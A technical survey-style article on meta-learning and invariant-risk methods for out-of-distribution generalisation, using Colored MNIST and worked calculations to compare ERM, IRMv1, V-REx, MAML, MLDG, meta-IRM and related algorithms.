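# Meta-learning invariant predictors across environments for out-of-distribution generalisation

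## Spurious correlations, environments and the idea of an invariant predictor

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Models are usually trained on the assumption that future examples will come from the same source as past ones. Often they come from another hospital, camera or year instead, and accuracy can drop sharply. A frequent cause is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label whose strength or sign changes from one source of data to the next. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. A network that sorts the pictures by background gets a low training error but fails on a cow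 on a beach.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a model by making a trial update and then choosing the real update to improve the trial's result. Researchers have applied it to out-of-distribution generalisation since 2017. They update a model on data from one source, test the updated model on another source, and change the original model so that the test result improves. A rival approach keeps ordinary training but adds a penalty to the loss for differences between sources. Researchers have tried both approaches on the same small artificial problem, where most of the field's ideas are easiest to see.

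### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image goes through four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0–4, 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result, $y$, is the label that the model has to predict.
3. Copy $y$ into a colour code, and flip the code with probability $p_e$.
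4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Only $p_e$ differs between the three sets. It is 0.1 in the first training set, 0.2 in the second and 0.9 in the test set, so colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images, respectively.

The label flip in step 2 is independent of the image, so the best guess from the digit's shape is the preliminary label, which is wrong a quarter of the time. No predictor that uses shape alone can expect to exceed 75% accuracy, however large the network, and this limit is the same in all three data sets. The colour code is generated from the label after the flip, so colour carries information about $y$ that shape does not.

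Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, pools the training data and minimises the average loss. If the two training sets are equally large, colour matches the label in 85% of the pool. When an image's shape indicates label 1 and its colour indicates label 0, either shape is right and colour wrong, with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, or shape is wrong and colour right, with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. Label 0 is therefore nearly twice as likely. The best predictor for the pool follows colour whenever shape and colour disagree, so its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% in the test.

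Real networks come close to this. In the experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from chance. The training accuracy is slightly above 85%, which suggests that the network also fitted some of the noise in individual images. The same kind of network, trained on greyscale images and so without colour information, scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set.

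*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Each bit is 1 or −1, as is the label. Under squared loss, the best pooled prediction is the average label for each combination of bits. When both bits are 1, for instance, it is (0.6375 − 0.0375) / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.889.

| Shape | Colour | ERM prediction | Shape-only prediction |
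|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

The sign of the ERM prediction follows colour in every row. On test data with the colour link reversed, the sign is wrong 90% of the time and the loss (half the squared error) is 0.985. A predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, and the shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.375 on both training and test data.

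ERM is working as intended here, since colour is the better predictor in the training data. The gap between 0.1 and 0.2 is the sign that colour is unreliable, and pooling the data removes it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that ordinary practice routinely removes this kind of information. The original data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but its makers shuffled the data into similar mixes, which removed any evidence of what stays stable from writer to writer.

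A good score on the reversed test set does not prove that a model ignores colour, because a predictor that uses colour with the training association reversed would score 90% there. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, argue more generally that a single test set can give a false sense of invariance, and instead evaluate models across a range of strengths of colour–label correlation.

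### Environments, risks and invariant predictors

The general theory calls each of these data sets an environment. An environment $e$ is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution $P_e(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Much of the literature uses the word "domain" for the same thing. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

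Here $\ell$ is the loss function, which measures the error on one example. Write $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the training environments and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ for every environment in which someone might use the model. ERM minimises the sum of $R_e(f)$ over $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ (when the environments are equally large). The real aim is to keep the worst risk over $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ low:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R_e(f)$$

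Nobody has data from most of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, so any method needs an assumption that ties the unseen environments to the seen ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that some statistical regularity must hold across training and test, and that algorithms differ in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it.

A model $f = w \circ \varphi$ consists of a representation $\varphi$, which turns an input into features, and a head $w$, which classifies those features. An invariant predictor is one whose representation allows a single head to be optimal in every environment. Colored MNIST illustrates which representations meet this condition. For a red digit between 5 and 9, the table gives the probability that the label is 1 given only what the representation keeps, assuming that digits from 0 to 4 and from 5 to 9 are equally common.

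| The representation keeps | $p_e = 0.1$ | $p_e = 0.2$ | $p_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| shape and colour | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the first and last rows are constant across environments. A head on top of shape can output 75% and be right in every environment, while a head that uses colour needs a different setting in each. The last row is a problem because a representation that discards all information is perfectly invariant but useless.

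Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) deals with this by asking for low risk and invariance together:

$$\min_{\varphi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \varphi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

The constraint requires that $w$ do at least as well as any other head $\bar w$ in each training environment, for the same $\varphi$. Minimising the sum of risks then selects the most predictive of the representations that satisfy it. In the two-bit problem, only the empty representation and shape satisfy the constraint, and shape has the lower sum of risks.

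There is a statistical way to read this. For squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) the optimal head outputs the expected label given the features. The constraint then amounts to a demand that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \varphi(X) = h]$ be equal across environments for every feature value $h$ that they share. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the condition for cross-entropy and unrestricted heads as

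$$Y \perp E \mid \varphi(X)$$

where $E$ is a variable that records which environment an example came from. In words, the label is independent of the environment given the representation. Someone who already knows the features learns nothing more about the label from hearing where the example came from. Colour fails this test, because a red digit has label 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.8 depending on the training set.

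IRM's advantage over ERM depends on which part of the distribution changes between environments. In Colored MNIST, the relationship between image and label changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this sets it apart from the other six data sets in DomainBed, their test suite for such methods. In Rotated MNIST, for example, the environments are angles of rotation, and a rotated 7 is still a 7. When only the inputs shift, a representation that keeps the whole image already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM has little advantage over ERM.

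### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The IRM problem is hard to solve directly because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the hard constraints with a penalty for how far the head $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The penalty is based on the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, which varies smoothly and, for a convex loss, is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. The distance between $w$ and the environment's own best head is a more obvious measure, but in a simple linear example it is discontinuous at the invariant representation, which makes it useless for gradient descent.

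One loophole remained. A model can scale its features down and its head up by the same factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged and drives the penalty towards zero. So they fixed the head at the number 1.0 and let the representation output the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R_e(\varphi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \varphi)\big|_{w=1.0} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

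In this formula, $w \cdot \varphi$ is the model's output multiplied by the number $w$, and $\nabla_w$ is the derivative of the environment's risk with respect to $w$, taken at $w = 1.0$. The number $w$ is a dummy head that stays fixed at 1.0, so training changes only $\varphi$. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how strongly violations are penalised, and $\lambda = 0$ gives back ERM.

A short calculation shows how the penalty discourages reliance on colour. Take a predictor that uses only colour, with its confidence fitted to the pooled data. It outputs a logit (a log-odds score) of plus or minus $c = \ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. In an environment where colour matches the label with probability $q$, the derivative of the log loss at $w = 1$ is $c\,(0.85 - q)$, which is −0.087 for $q = 0.9$ and +0.087 for $q = 0.8$. More confidence would therefore lower the loss in the first environment, and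 less would lower it in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the confidence unchanged. The penalty adds their squares, which gives 0.015. A shape-only predictor with logits of plus or minus $\ln 3$ has derivative zero in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

The weight $\lambda$ has to be large for the shape predictor to be selected. The colour predictor has risks of 0.336 and 0.509 in the two environments, while the shape predictor has a risk of 0.562 in both. The total risk is 0.279 lower for colour, so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.279/0.015, or about 19. Minimising the worst training risk, a common recipe for robustness, would also select colour, because its risk is lower in each environment. A method that correctly selects shape has to accept a higher loss in both training environments.

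Krueger and colleagues proposed a second penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). Their V-REx compares the risks themselves and leaves the head alone:

$$\min_{f} \ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) \; + \; \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training environments, Var is the variance of their risks, and $\beta \ge 0$ is the weight, with $\beta = 0$ again giving ERM. A predictor that uses colour does better where colour is more reliable, so its risks differ between environments, and V-REx penalises this difference. With the numbers above, the variance is 0.0075, and $\beta$ must exceed roughly 37 for the shape predictor to have a lower V-REx objective than this colour predictor.

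The two penalties behave differently when one environment is simply noisier than another. Even the best invariant predictor then has unequal risks across environments, and V-REx can push the model to predict equally badly in all of them, whereas the IRM condition allows such differences. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports experiments in which V-REx outperforms IRM when the distribution of inputs also shifts.

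The Colored MNIST approach also works for text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared ERM and IRMv1 on book reviews, news articles and film plots, using three kinds of spurious correlation. In the first, the label generates the misleading feature, as it does with colour. They inserted a token before words such as "the" and "of" that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. In the second, a hidden factor influences both the label and the feature. The third is selection bias, where the way examples are collected creates the link, as in the cow-on-grass case. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed test data in all nine combinations of text type and correlation, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data. They trained only a linear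 layer on top of a frozen language model, so the results isolate the effect of the objective but don't show what happens when the whole network is trained.

In all of these cases, the experimenters chose environments that expose the shortcut. Results elsewhere are weaker, and Lopez-Paz, who co-invented IRM, concedes that the evidence for its superiority over ERM was limited.

### Meta-learning and MAML

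The meta-learning methods instead start from MAML, an algorithm that Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* for learning new tasks from very few examples. MAML looks for initial parameters $\theta$ from which one or a few steps of gradient descent lead to a good model for a new task.

Training runs in two nested loops. For each task $i$ in a batch, the inner loop takes a trial step on a handful of examples:

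$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The outer loop then measures the loss of the updated parameters $\theta'_i$ on fresh examples from the same task. This is the meta-loss. The outer loop adds it up over the batch and changes the original $\theta$ so as to reduce the total:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

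where $\eta$ is the size of the real step. After that the algorithm discards the trial parameters and starts again from the new $\theta$.

Finn and colleagues illustrate the method with sine waves. Each task is to predict a sine curve with its own amplitude (0.1 to 5.0) and phase (0 to π) from ten points. A network trained in the ordinary way on all the curves adapts badly to a new one, because its training data contains contradictory outputs for the same input. The MAML network fits a new curve after one gradient step. Even when the points all come from one half of the input range, it can predict the other half, because its initial weights already encode that the curves are periodic.

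The expensive part is the outer gradient. The trial parameters $\theta'_i$ depend on $\theta$ both directly and through the inner gradient, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta'_i) = \big(I - \alpha H_i(\theta)\big)\, g_i(\theta'_i)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $g_i(\theta'_i)$ is the ordinary gradient of the outer loss at the updated parameters, and $H_i(\theta)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss at the starting point. The factor in brackets accounts for how changing the starting point changes the trial step. Software needs only the product of $H_i$ with a vector, so it never has to form the full matrix, but computing that product takes an additional backward pass through the network.

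First-order MAML drops the second derivatives, which reduces the bracket to the identity and the outer gradient to $g_i(\theta'_i)$. The trial step still matters because the algorithm evaluates this gradient at $\theta'_i$ rather than at $\theta$. On MiniImagenet, an image-recognition test with five unfamiliar classes, first-order MAML scored 48.07% with one labelled example per class, against 48.70% for full MAML. With five examples per class, the scores were 63.15% and 63.11%. Both differences are well within the error bars, and dropping the second derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation that networks of this type are locally almost linear, which would make most second derivatives close to zero.

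### From fast adaptation to no adaptation

MAML assumes that the user has a few labelled examples of the new task and can fine-tune on them. In domain generalisation, the problem that Colored MNIST illustrates, no examples from the target domain are available during training. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, uses this difference to separate domain generalisation from MAML's setting. A method that uses even unlabelled test inputs during training belongs to a neighbouring problem, domain adaptation.

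This changes the purpose of the inner loop. In MAML, the trial step simulates an update that will be made after training, whereas in domain generalisation the model is used with the parameters $\theta$ as they stand. Training should therefore also reward a different quality. Finn and colleagues describe their method as making the loss on new tasks highly sensitive to the parameters, so that a small step brings a large gain, but this sensitivity is of no direct use when no step can be taken.

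The trial step can still simulate a change of environment if the outer loop tests it on data from a different environment. *Learning to Generalize* (Li et al., 2017) bases MLDG (Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization) on this idea, and *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) uses it in meta-IRM to address the IRM problem without IRMv1's fixed head.

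## Training on one environment and scoring on another: MLDG and meta-IRM

MLDG and meta-IRM choose and combine environments differently for the inner and outer loops, which affects both the predictors they favour and the computation they need.

### MLDG

In the language of MLDG, the training environments are source domains, and the environment in which someone will eventually use the model is the target domain. With $S$ source domains, the algorithm in *Learning to Generalize* repeats four steps:

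1. Split the source domains at random into $S - V$ meta-train domains and $V$ meta-test domains.
2. Compute the average loss $F(\theta)$ over the meta-train domains and take a trial step, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha F'(\theta)$.
3. Compute the average loss $G(\theta')$ of the updated model on the meta-test domains.
4. Discard $\theta'$ and take a real step from $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \big[ F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)) \big]$$

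Here $F'(\theta)$ is the gradient of $F$, $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are the sizes of the trial step and the real step, and $\beta$ is the weight of the held-out loss.

Because the split is random, no source domain has a fixed role. In one experiment, a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the domains differed in the length of the pole. Training used six lengths, and each iteration held out one of the 15 possible pairs. Three other lengths, never used in training, were the targets. Because this was reinforcement learning, the data came from the program's own attempts, so after each trial step the updated program had to play new games with the held-out poles before the algorithm could compute $G$.

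The gradient of the combined objective has two parts:

$$F'(\theta) + \beta\,\big(I - \alpha H_F(\theta)\big)\, G'(\theta')$$

The first part is the ordinary training gradient on the meta-train domains. The second is the gradient of the held-out loss at the trial parameters, multiplied by the factor in brackets. As in MAML, this factor corrects for the effect of $\theta$ on the trial step, and $H_F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. If the trial step improves the meta-train domains through a shortcut that fails on the held-out ones, $G$ goes up, and the real update moves $\theta$ towards values where such a step does less harm. For small $\alpha$, a Taylor expansion shows that the objective rewards gradients that agree across domains.

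Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the trial step and leaves $F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta)$, which amounts to ordinary training on all the source domains. *Learning to Generalize* uses this to isolate the effect of the trial step on PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch). Each style in turn served as the target. The average accuracy was 70.0% for MLDG, 67.9% with $\alpha = 0$, and 67.2% for a baseline that pooled the data.

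This supports the trial step, but the margin over the baseline is uncertain. In *MetaReg*, Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018) ran the pooled baseline themselves with the same type of network and averaged 69.3% over five runs, which reduces MLDG's lead from 2.8 percentage points to 0.7.

A variant called MLDG-GN replaces the held-out loss with the squared norm of its gradient, $\|G'(\theta')\|^2$. The idea is that a model that has learned what the domains share should need no further change on the held-out ones. The gradient can also be small where the model is bad, so this variant has to start from a model already trained in the ordinary way. Its results were erratic: it scored best of all the methods when only the length of the pole varied, was barely better than the baseline on PACS, and failed every trial of a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill.

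### Meta-IRM

Meta-IRM takes a separate trial step for every training environment. Write $R_i$ for the risk in environment $i$. One iteration of the algorithm that Bae and colleagues propose runs as follows:

1. For each environment $i$, start from $\theta$ and take a trial step on that environment alone: $\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta R_i(\theta)$.
2. Compute the risk of each adapted copy in the other environments, $R_j(\theta'_i)$ for $j \neq i$. These are the meta-losses.
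3. Compute the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the meta-losses.
4. Discard the copies and update the original parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \Big[ \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} R_j(\theta'_i) + \lambda \sigma \Big]$$

The condition $j \neq i$ is the main difference from MAML, which tests each copy on fresh examples of the task it adapted to. When Bae and colleagues dropped this condition, the trained model relied on colour much as an ERM-trained model does. On the method's project page, Bae, Choi and Lee explain that spurious correlations vary between environments, so combining gradients from different environments should cancel them out and leave the invariant features.

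On Colored MNIST the cancellation is far from complete. The colour-only predictor fitted to the pooled data has logits of plus or minus 1.735. Here the trial step changes only the size of these logits, with $\alpha = 1$. A step on the first environment, where colour matches the label 90% of the time, raises the size to 1.785, and the risk in the second environment rises from 0.509 to 0.512. A step on the second environment lowers the size to 1.685, and the risk in the first rises from 0.336 to 0.339. The two meta-losses, 0.512 and 0.339, add up to 0.851.

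A trial step leaves the best shape-only predictor unchanged, so its meta-losses stay at 0.562 each, or 1.125 in total. The colour predictor still has a lower total, which rises only to 0.907 even if each copy fully adapts its confidence. Colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both training environments, so a copy that adapts to one still does well in the other.

The auxiliary term $\lambda\sigma$ can reverse this ranking. The standard deviation is 0.087 for the colour predictor and zero for the shape predictor, so in the one-step example shape has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.2. The term works by reweighting the meta-losses. If there are $N$ of them, $L_1$ to $L_N$, with mean $\bar L$, the outer gradient is

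$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big( 1 + \lambda\, \frac{L_k - \bar L}{N \sigma} \Big) \nabla_\theta L_k$$

Meta-losses above the mean get more weight than those below it. With two environments, the weights are $1 + \lambda/2$ and $1 - \lambda/2$. When $\lambda$ is greater than 2, the smaller weight is negative, so the update raises the loss in the easier environment, which is necessary for the model to stop relying on colour.

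But Bae and colleagues normally give the auxiliary term a very small weight and regard the two loops as the main mechanism. Without the term, their method still did far better than ERM on the reversed test set. The calculation cannot explain this result, because it covers only two fixed predictors and a trial step that changes a single number. The size and number of the trial steps probably matter, and two other parts of the method may matter too.

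Gaussian DropGrad, a form of gradient dropout, multiplies the inner-loop gradients by random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the dropout rate. For $p = 0.1$ the standard deviation is 0.33, so most entries of the gradient change by less than a third. The noise is meant to prevent meta-overfitting, in which the outer loop fits the tasks it has seen and learns little that carries over to new ones. Colored MNIST has only two environments, far fewer than the number of tasks meta-learning usually uses.

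The other is an unusual stopping rule. Bae and colleagues stop training when the standard deviation of the losses on validation data (examples set aside for checking) across the training environments falls below a preset threshold. Training commonly stops when the validation loss no longer falls. But here the validation data come from the training environments, where using colour also lowers the loss, so a low validation loss may just mean that the model has learned colour.

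The rule needs no data from the test environment, but it makes sense only once the model has begun to fit the training data. An untrained network that gives even odds for every image has a loss of 0.693 in each environment, so its spread is zero. The rule also assumes that the environments are equally difficult. If one is noisier, both the rule and the auxiliary term penalise a good invariant predictor, as V-REx does.

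Like MLDG, meta-IRM deploys the unadapted parameters $\theta$, the common starting point of all the copies.

### How the two algorithms differ

The contrast is clearest with two environments. An iteration of MLDG then reduces

$$R_1(\theta) + \beta R_2\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla R_1(\theta)\big)$$

or the same expression with the environments exchanged. Meta-IRM reduces

$$R_2\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla R_1(\theta)\big) + R_1\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla R_2(\theta)\big) + \lambda\sigma$$

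With $\beta = 1$, averaging the MLDG objective over the two possible splits gives half the ordinary total loss plus half the sum of the two meta-losses. This is the average of the ERM objective and the meta-IRM objective without its auxiliary term.

MLDG's objective includes the ordinary loss, so it directly measures how well the deployed parameters $\theta$ predict. The meta-IRM objective contains only the losses of the adapted copies. This hardly matters when the trial steps are small, because the copies stay close to $\theta$. With large or repeated steps, $\theta$ could in principle be a good starting point but a poor predictor, which is acceptable in MAML but not here. However, the ordinary loss also pulls MLDG towards any shortcut that works in the training environments.

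With more than two environments, the algorithms also divide the data in opposite ways. Suppose there are five and MLDG holds out one at a time. MLDG takes one trial step on the average loss over four environments and tests the result on the fifth. Meta-IRM takes five trial steps, each on a single environment, and tests each resulting copy of the model on the other four.

MLDG averages the losses of the meta-train domains before taking its trial step, which can hide a conflict among them. If the meta-train domains are the two Colored MNIST training sets and the model is the colour predictor fitted to their pooled data, the two gradients cancel. The trial step is then zero, whatever the held-out domain is. Meta-IRM takes a separate step on each environment, so the conflict still shows up in the meta-losses.

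Meta-IRM needs more computation because of its separate steps. In the table, one pass means either computing the gradient of one environment's loss at one setting of the parameters or multiplying one environment's second derivatives by a vector. The counts assume a single trial step per copy, one held-out domain in MLDG, and every possible meta-loss in meta-IRM.

| | ERM | MLDG | Meta-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
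| **Two environments** | | | |
| Adapted copies | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta-losses | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second-derivative products | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total passes | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Five environments** | | | |
| Adapted copies | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Meta-losses | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Gradients | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Second-derivative products | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total passes | 5 | 9 | 30 |

For $E$ environments the totals are $E$ for ERM, $2E - 1$ for MLDG and $E^2 + E$ for meta-IRM. The auxiliary term doesn't add to the count, because it only reweights gradients that meta-IRM already computes. Meta-IRM can also test each copy on a random sample of the other environments. With one test environment per copy, the total for five environments falls from 30 to 15. A first-order version would also avoid computing the second-derivative products, but it was clearly less accurate in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

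### What else the outer loop can train

Both algorithms use the outer loop to train the model's own weights with the ordinary classification loss. *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey, separates how to build the episodes (the rounds of trial training and testing) from which parameters to meta-learn. Several methods keep MLDG's split into training and held-out domains but train something else or use a different loss.

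**A regulariser.** Balaji and colleagues had two objections to MLDG. Its MAML-like objective is better suited to fast adaptation, and differentiating through the trial steps is hard to scale to deep networks. In MetaReg, the outer loop instead trains a regulariser, which is a term in the loss that discourages some settings of the weights. It applies only to the head:

$$\sum_k \rho_k |w_k|$$

Here $w_k$ are the weights of the head and $\rho_k$ are the learned coefficients. A positive $\rho_k$ shrinks $w_k$ towards zero, while a negative one makes it grow.

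Training starts with a shared feature network and a separate head for each source domain. Each head is trained only on its own domain, so it picks up that domain's peculiarities. The algorithm then chooses two domains at random, $a$ and $b$, and copies the head for $a$. It trains the copy for several steps on $a$ with the regulariser, measures its loss on $b$ without the regulariser, and changes the regulariser's coefficients to reduce that loss.

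For a single trial step of size $\alpha$, the derivative of the loss on $b$ with respect to $\rho_k$ is $-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(w_k)\,g_k$, where $g_k$ is the derivative of the same loss with respect to $w_k$ after the step. The coefficient therefore increases when a weight of smaller magnitude would help on $b$. After learning the coefficients, Balaji and colleagues freeze them and train a new head from scratch on all the source domains.

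Confining the meta-learning to the head keeps the computation small. In the experiments with ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, the head was only the last layer. However, ordinary training still determines the features. If the feature network has mixed shape and colour together, the regulariser can only change how much weight the head gives to the mixture.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation*, pointed out that a MetaReg-style regulariser for a whole network would need as many coefficients as the network has weights. They proposed learning an auxiliary loss with a critic, a small network that takes the features of a batch of images and outputs a single non-negative number, which is added to the feature extractor's loss. The critic either processes each image's features separately and averages the results, or works from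 the covariances of the features. In both designs, the order of the images does not affect the output.

To train the critic, the algorithm compares two trial updates of the feature extractor. One, $\theta_{old}$, follows the classification loss alone. The other, $\theta_{new}$, also follows the critic's output. With $L$ for the classification loss on the held-out domains, the critic's meta-loss is

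$$\tanh\big( L(\theta_{new}) - L(\theta_{old}) \big)$$

which is negative if the critic has helped. The real update then changes the feature extractor to reduce both the classification loss and the critic's output, and changes the critic to reduce the meta-loss. Li and colleagues include $L(\theta_{old})$ as a baseline that keeps the gradients stable. It can do so only in combination with the tanh function: $\theta_{old}$ does not depend on the critic, so in a plain difference the baseline would drop out of the gradient.

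Because the critic works on features rather than predictions, the method also applies when the target domain has different classes from the source domains. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a feature extractor on six image collections and fitted simple classifiers to its features on four others. IRM's definition of an invariant predictor does not cover this case, because no single head can be optimal for different sets of classes.

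**Feature-alignment losses.** Dou, Castro and colleagues (2019) developed MASF in *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features*. Its outer loop also trains the model's weights, but it doesn't use the classification loss on the held-out domain. They argued that this loss carries too little information about the features because it depends only on the class probabilities. Each iteration takes a trial step on the classification loss of two source domains, then computes two other losses with the updated parameters.

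The global loss measures how differently the model confuses classes across domains. For each domain, the algorithm averages the features of all the images in a class and passes the average through the head to get class probabilities, which might show, for example, that cartoon dogs look more like horses than like houses. The loss is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between these probabilities in the trial domains and in a third, held-out domain. The local loss draws images with the same label together in feature space, whatever their domain, and pushes images with different labels apart. The real update reduces a weighted sum of these two losses and the ordinary classification loss on the trial domains.

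This should help when the domains differ in style, as in PACS, but it is less obviously suited to spurious correlations. In the Colored MNIST training data, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so a loss that groups images by label would tend to favour colour.

**An invariant representation.** Jia and Zhang (2022), in *Meta-learning the invariant representation for domain generalization*, put a measure of invariance into both loops. For a representation $\varphi$ and two domains $a$ and $b$, the measure is

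$$\mathrm{disc}(a, b) = \sup_{g} \big| \epsilon_a(g \circ \varphi) - \epsilon_b(g \circ \varphi) \big|$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is the error in domain $a$ and $g$ ranges over all possible heads. This discrepancy is the largest difference in error between the two domains that any head can produce from the features. If the representation keeps only colour, the discrepancy between the two Colored MNIST training sets is 0.1, since a head that follows colour is wrong on 10% of one set and 20% of the other. For shape it is zero.

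In practice the algorithm trains a separate classifier for each pair of domains to make the gap as large as possible, and updates the features to make it smaller. The inner loop reduces the discrepancies among the trial domains. The outer loop uses the updated features to measure and reduce the discrepancies between these domains and a held-out one, ignoring second derivatives. A separate step reduces the classification loss. Because the inner loop needs at least two trial domains, the method requires at least three source domains and cannot run both loops on the standard Colored MNIST problem.

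The next stage trains the features further on all the source domains with the inner-loop loss and the classification loss. Jia and Zhang thus deploy adapted features, unlike MLDG and meta-IRM, although the adaptation uses only source data. The number of gradient computations per iteration also grows faster than in meta-IRM, in proportion to $N^3$ for $N$ source domains.

Jia and Zhang tested whether the choice of loss matters by swapping the losses in the two loops. The figures are average accuracies on PACS and on DomainNet, a larger collection of images from six domains.

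| Inner loop | Outer loop | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (discrepancy in a single loop) | none | 63.0% |
| classification | discrepancy | 63.6% |
| discrepancy and classification | classification | 63.4% |
| discrepancy | discrepancy | 65.5% |

They also added their discrepancy losses to a procedure modelled on MLDG, which raised its average from 63.1% to 64.5%. The results favour measuring invariance directly in both loops. But each figure averages only three runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

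*Domain Generalization* points out that the held-out tests in all of these methods simulate only the shifts between the source domains, so the model learns to be robust to those shifts and not necessarily to new ones.

**A few-shot initialisation.** The outer loop can also find a good starting point for adaptation, which was its original purpose in MAML. Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take a trial step on one task and measure the loss on another, much as in meta-IRM. They penalise the variance of the outer-loop gradients across tasks, whereas meta-IRM penalises the spread of the losses. Their model then adapts to a few labelled examples of each new task and predicts with the adapted parameters.

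On new tasks from a different image collection, this approach beat MAML by 0.9 to 10.1 percentage points. The reason for the gain is unclear. Each task has its own five classes, so a trial step on one task gives the model no information about which label belongs to which class in another. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they match the labels when they score the adapted model on a different task.

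## What a small cross-environment step rewards: agreement between gradients

When the trial step is small, a Taylor expansion shows what the outer loop of MLDG or meta-IRM measures. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the risk $R_i$ at $\theta$. A trial step on environment $i$ moves the parameters by $-\alpha g_i$, and to first order this changes the risk in environment $j$ by the inner product of the displacement with $g_j$:

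$$R_j(\theta - \alpha g_i) = R_j(\theta) - \alpha\, g_i \cdot g_j + O(\alpha^2)$$

The meta-loss is therefore the ordinary risk minus a reward for gradient agreement, measured by the inner product of the two environments' gradients. The inner product is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, so a small step that lowers the risk in one environment also lowers it in the other. If the gradients oppose each other, the step raises the other environment's risk and therefore the meta-loss.

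Applied to MLDG, the expansion turns the objective into

$$F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, F'(\theta) \cdot G'(\theta)$$

*Learning to Generalize* contrasts this with minimising $F + G$ alone, where the optimiser can focus on whichever set of domains is easier. The last term favours routes on which both losses fall together. In an artificial example of this effect, nine domains each have a two-class boundary that bends away from the same diagonal line in its own way. A small network trained on eight pooled domains learned a boundary that curved in one corner, while MLDG produced a nearly straight one.

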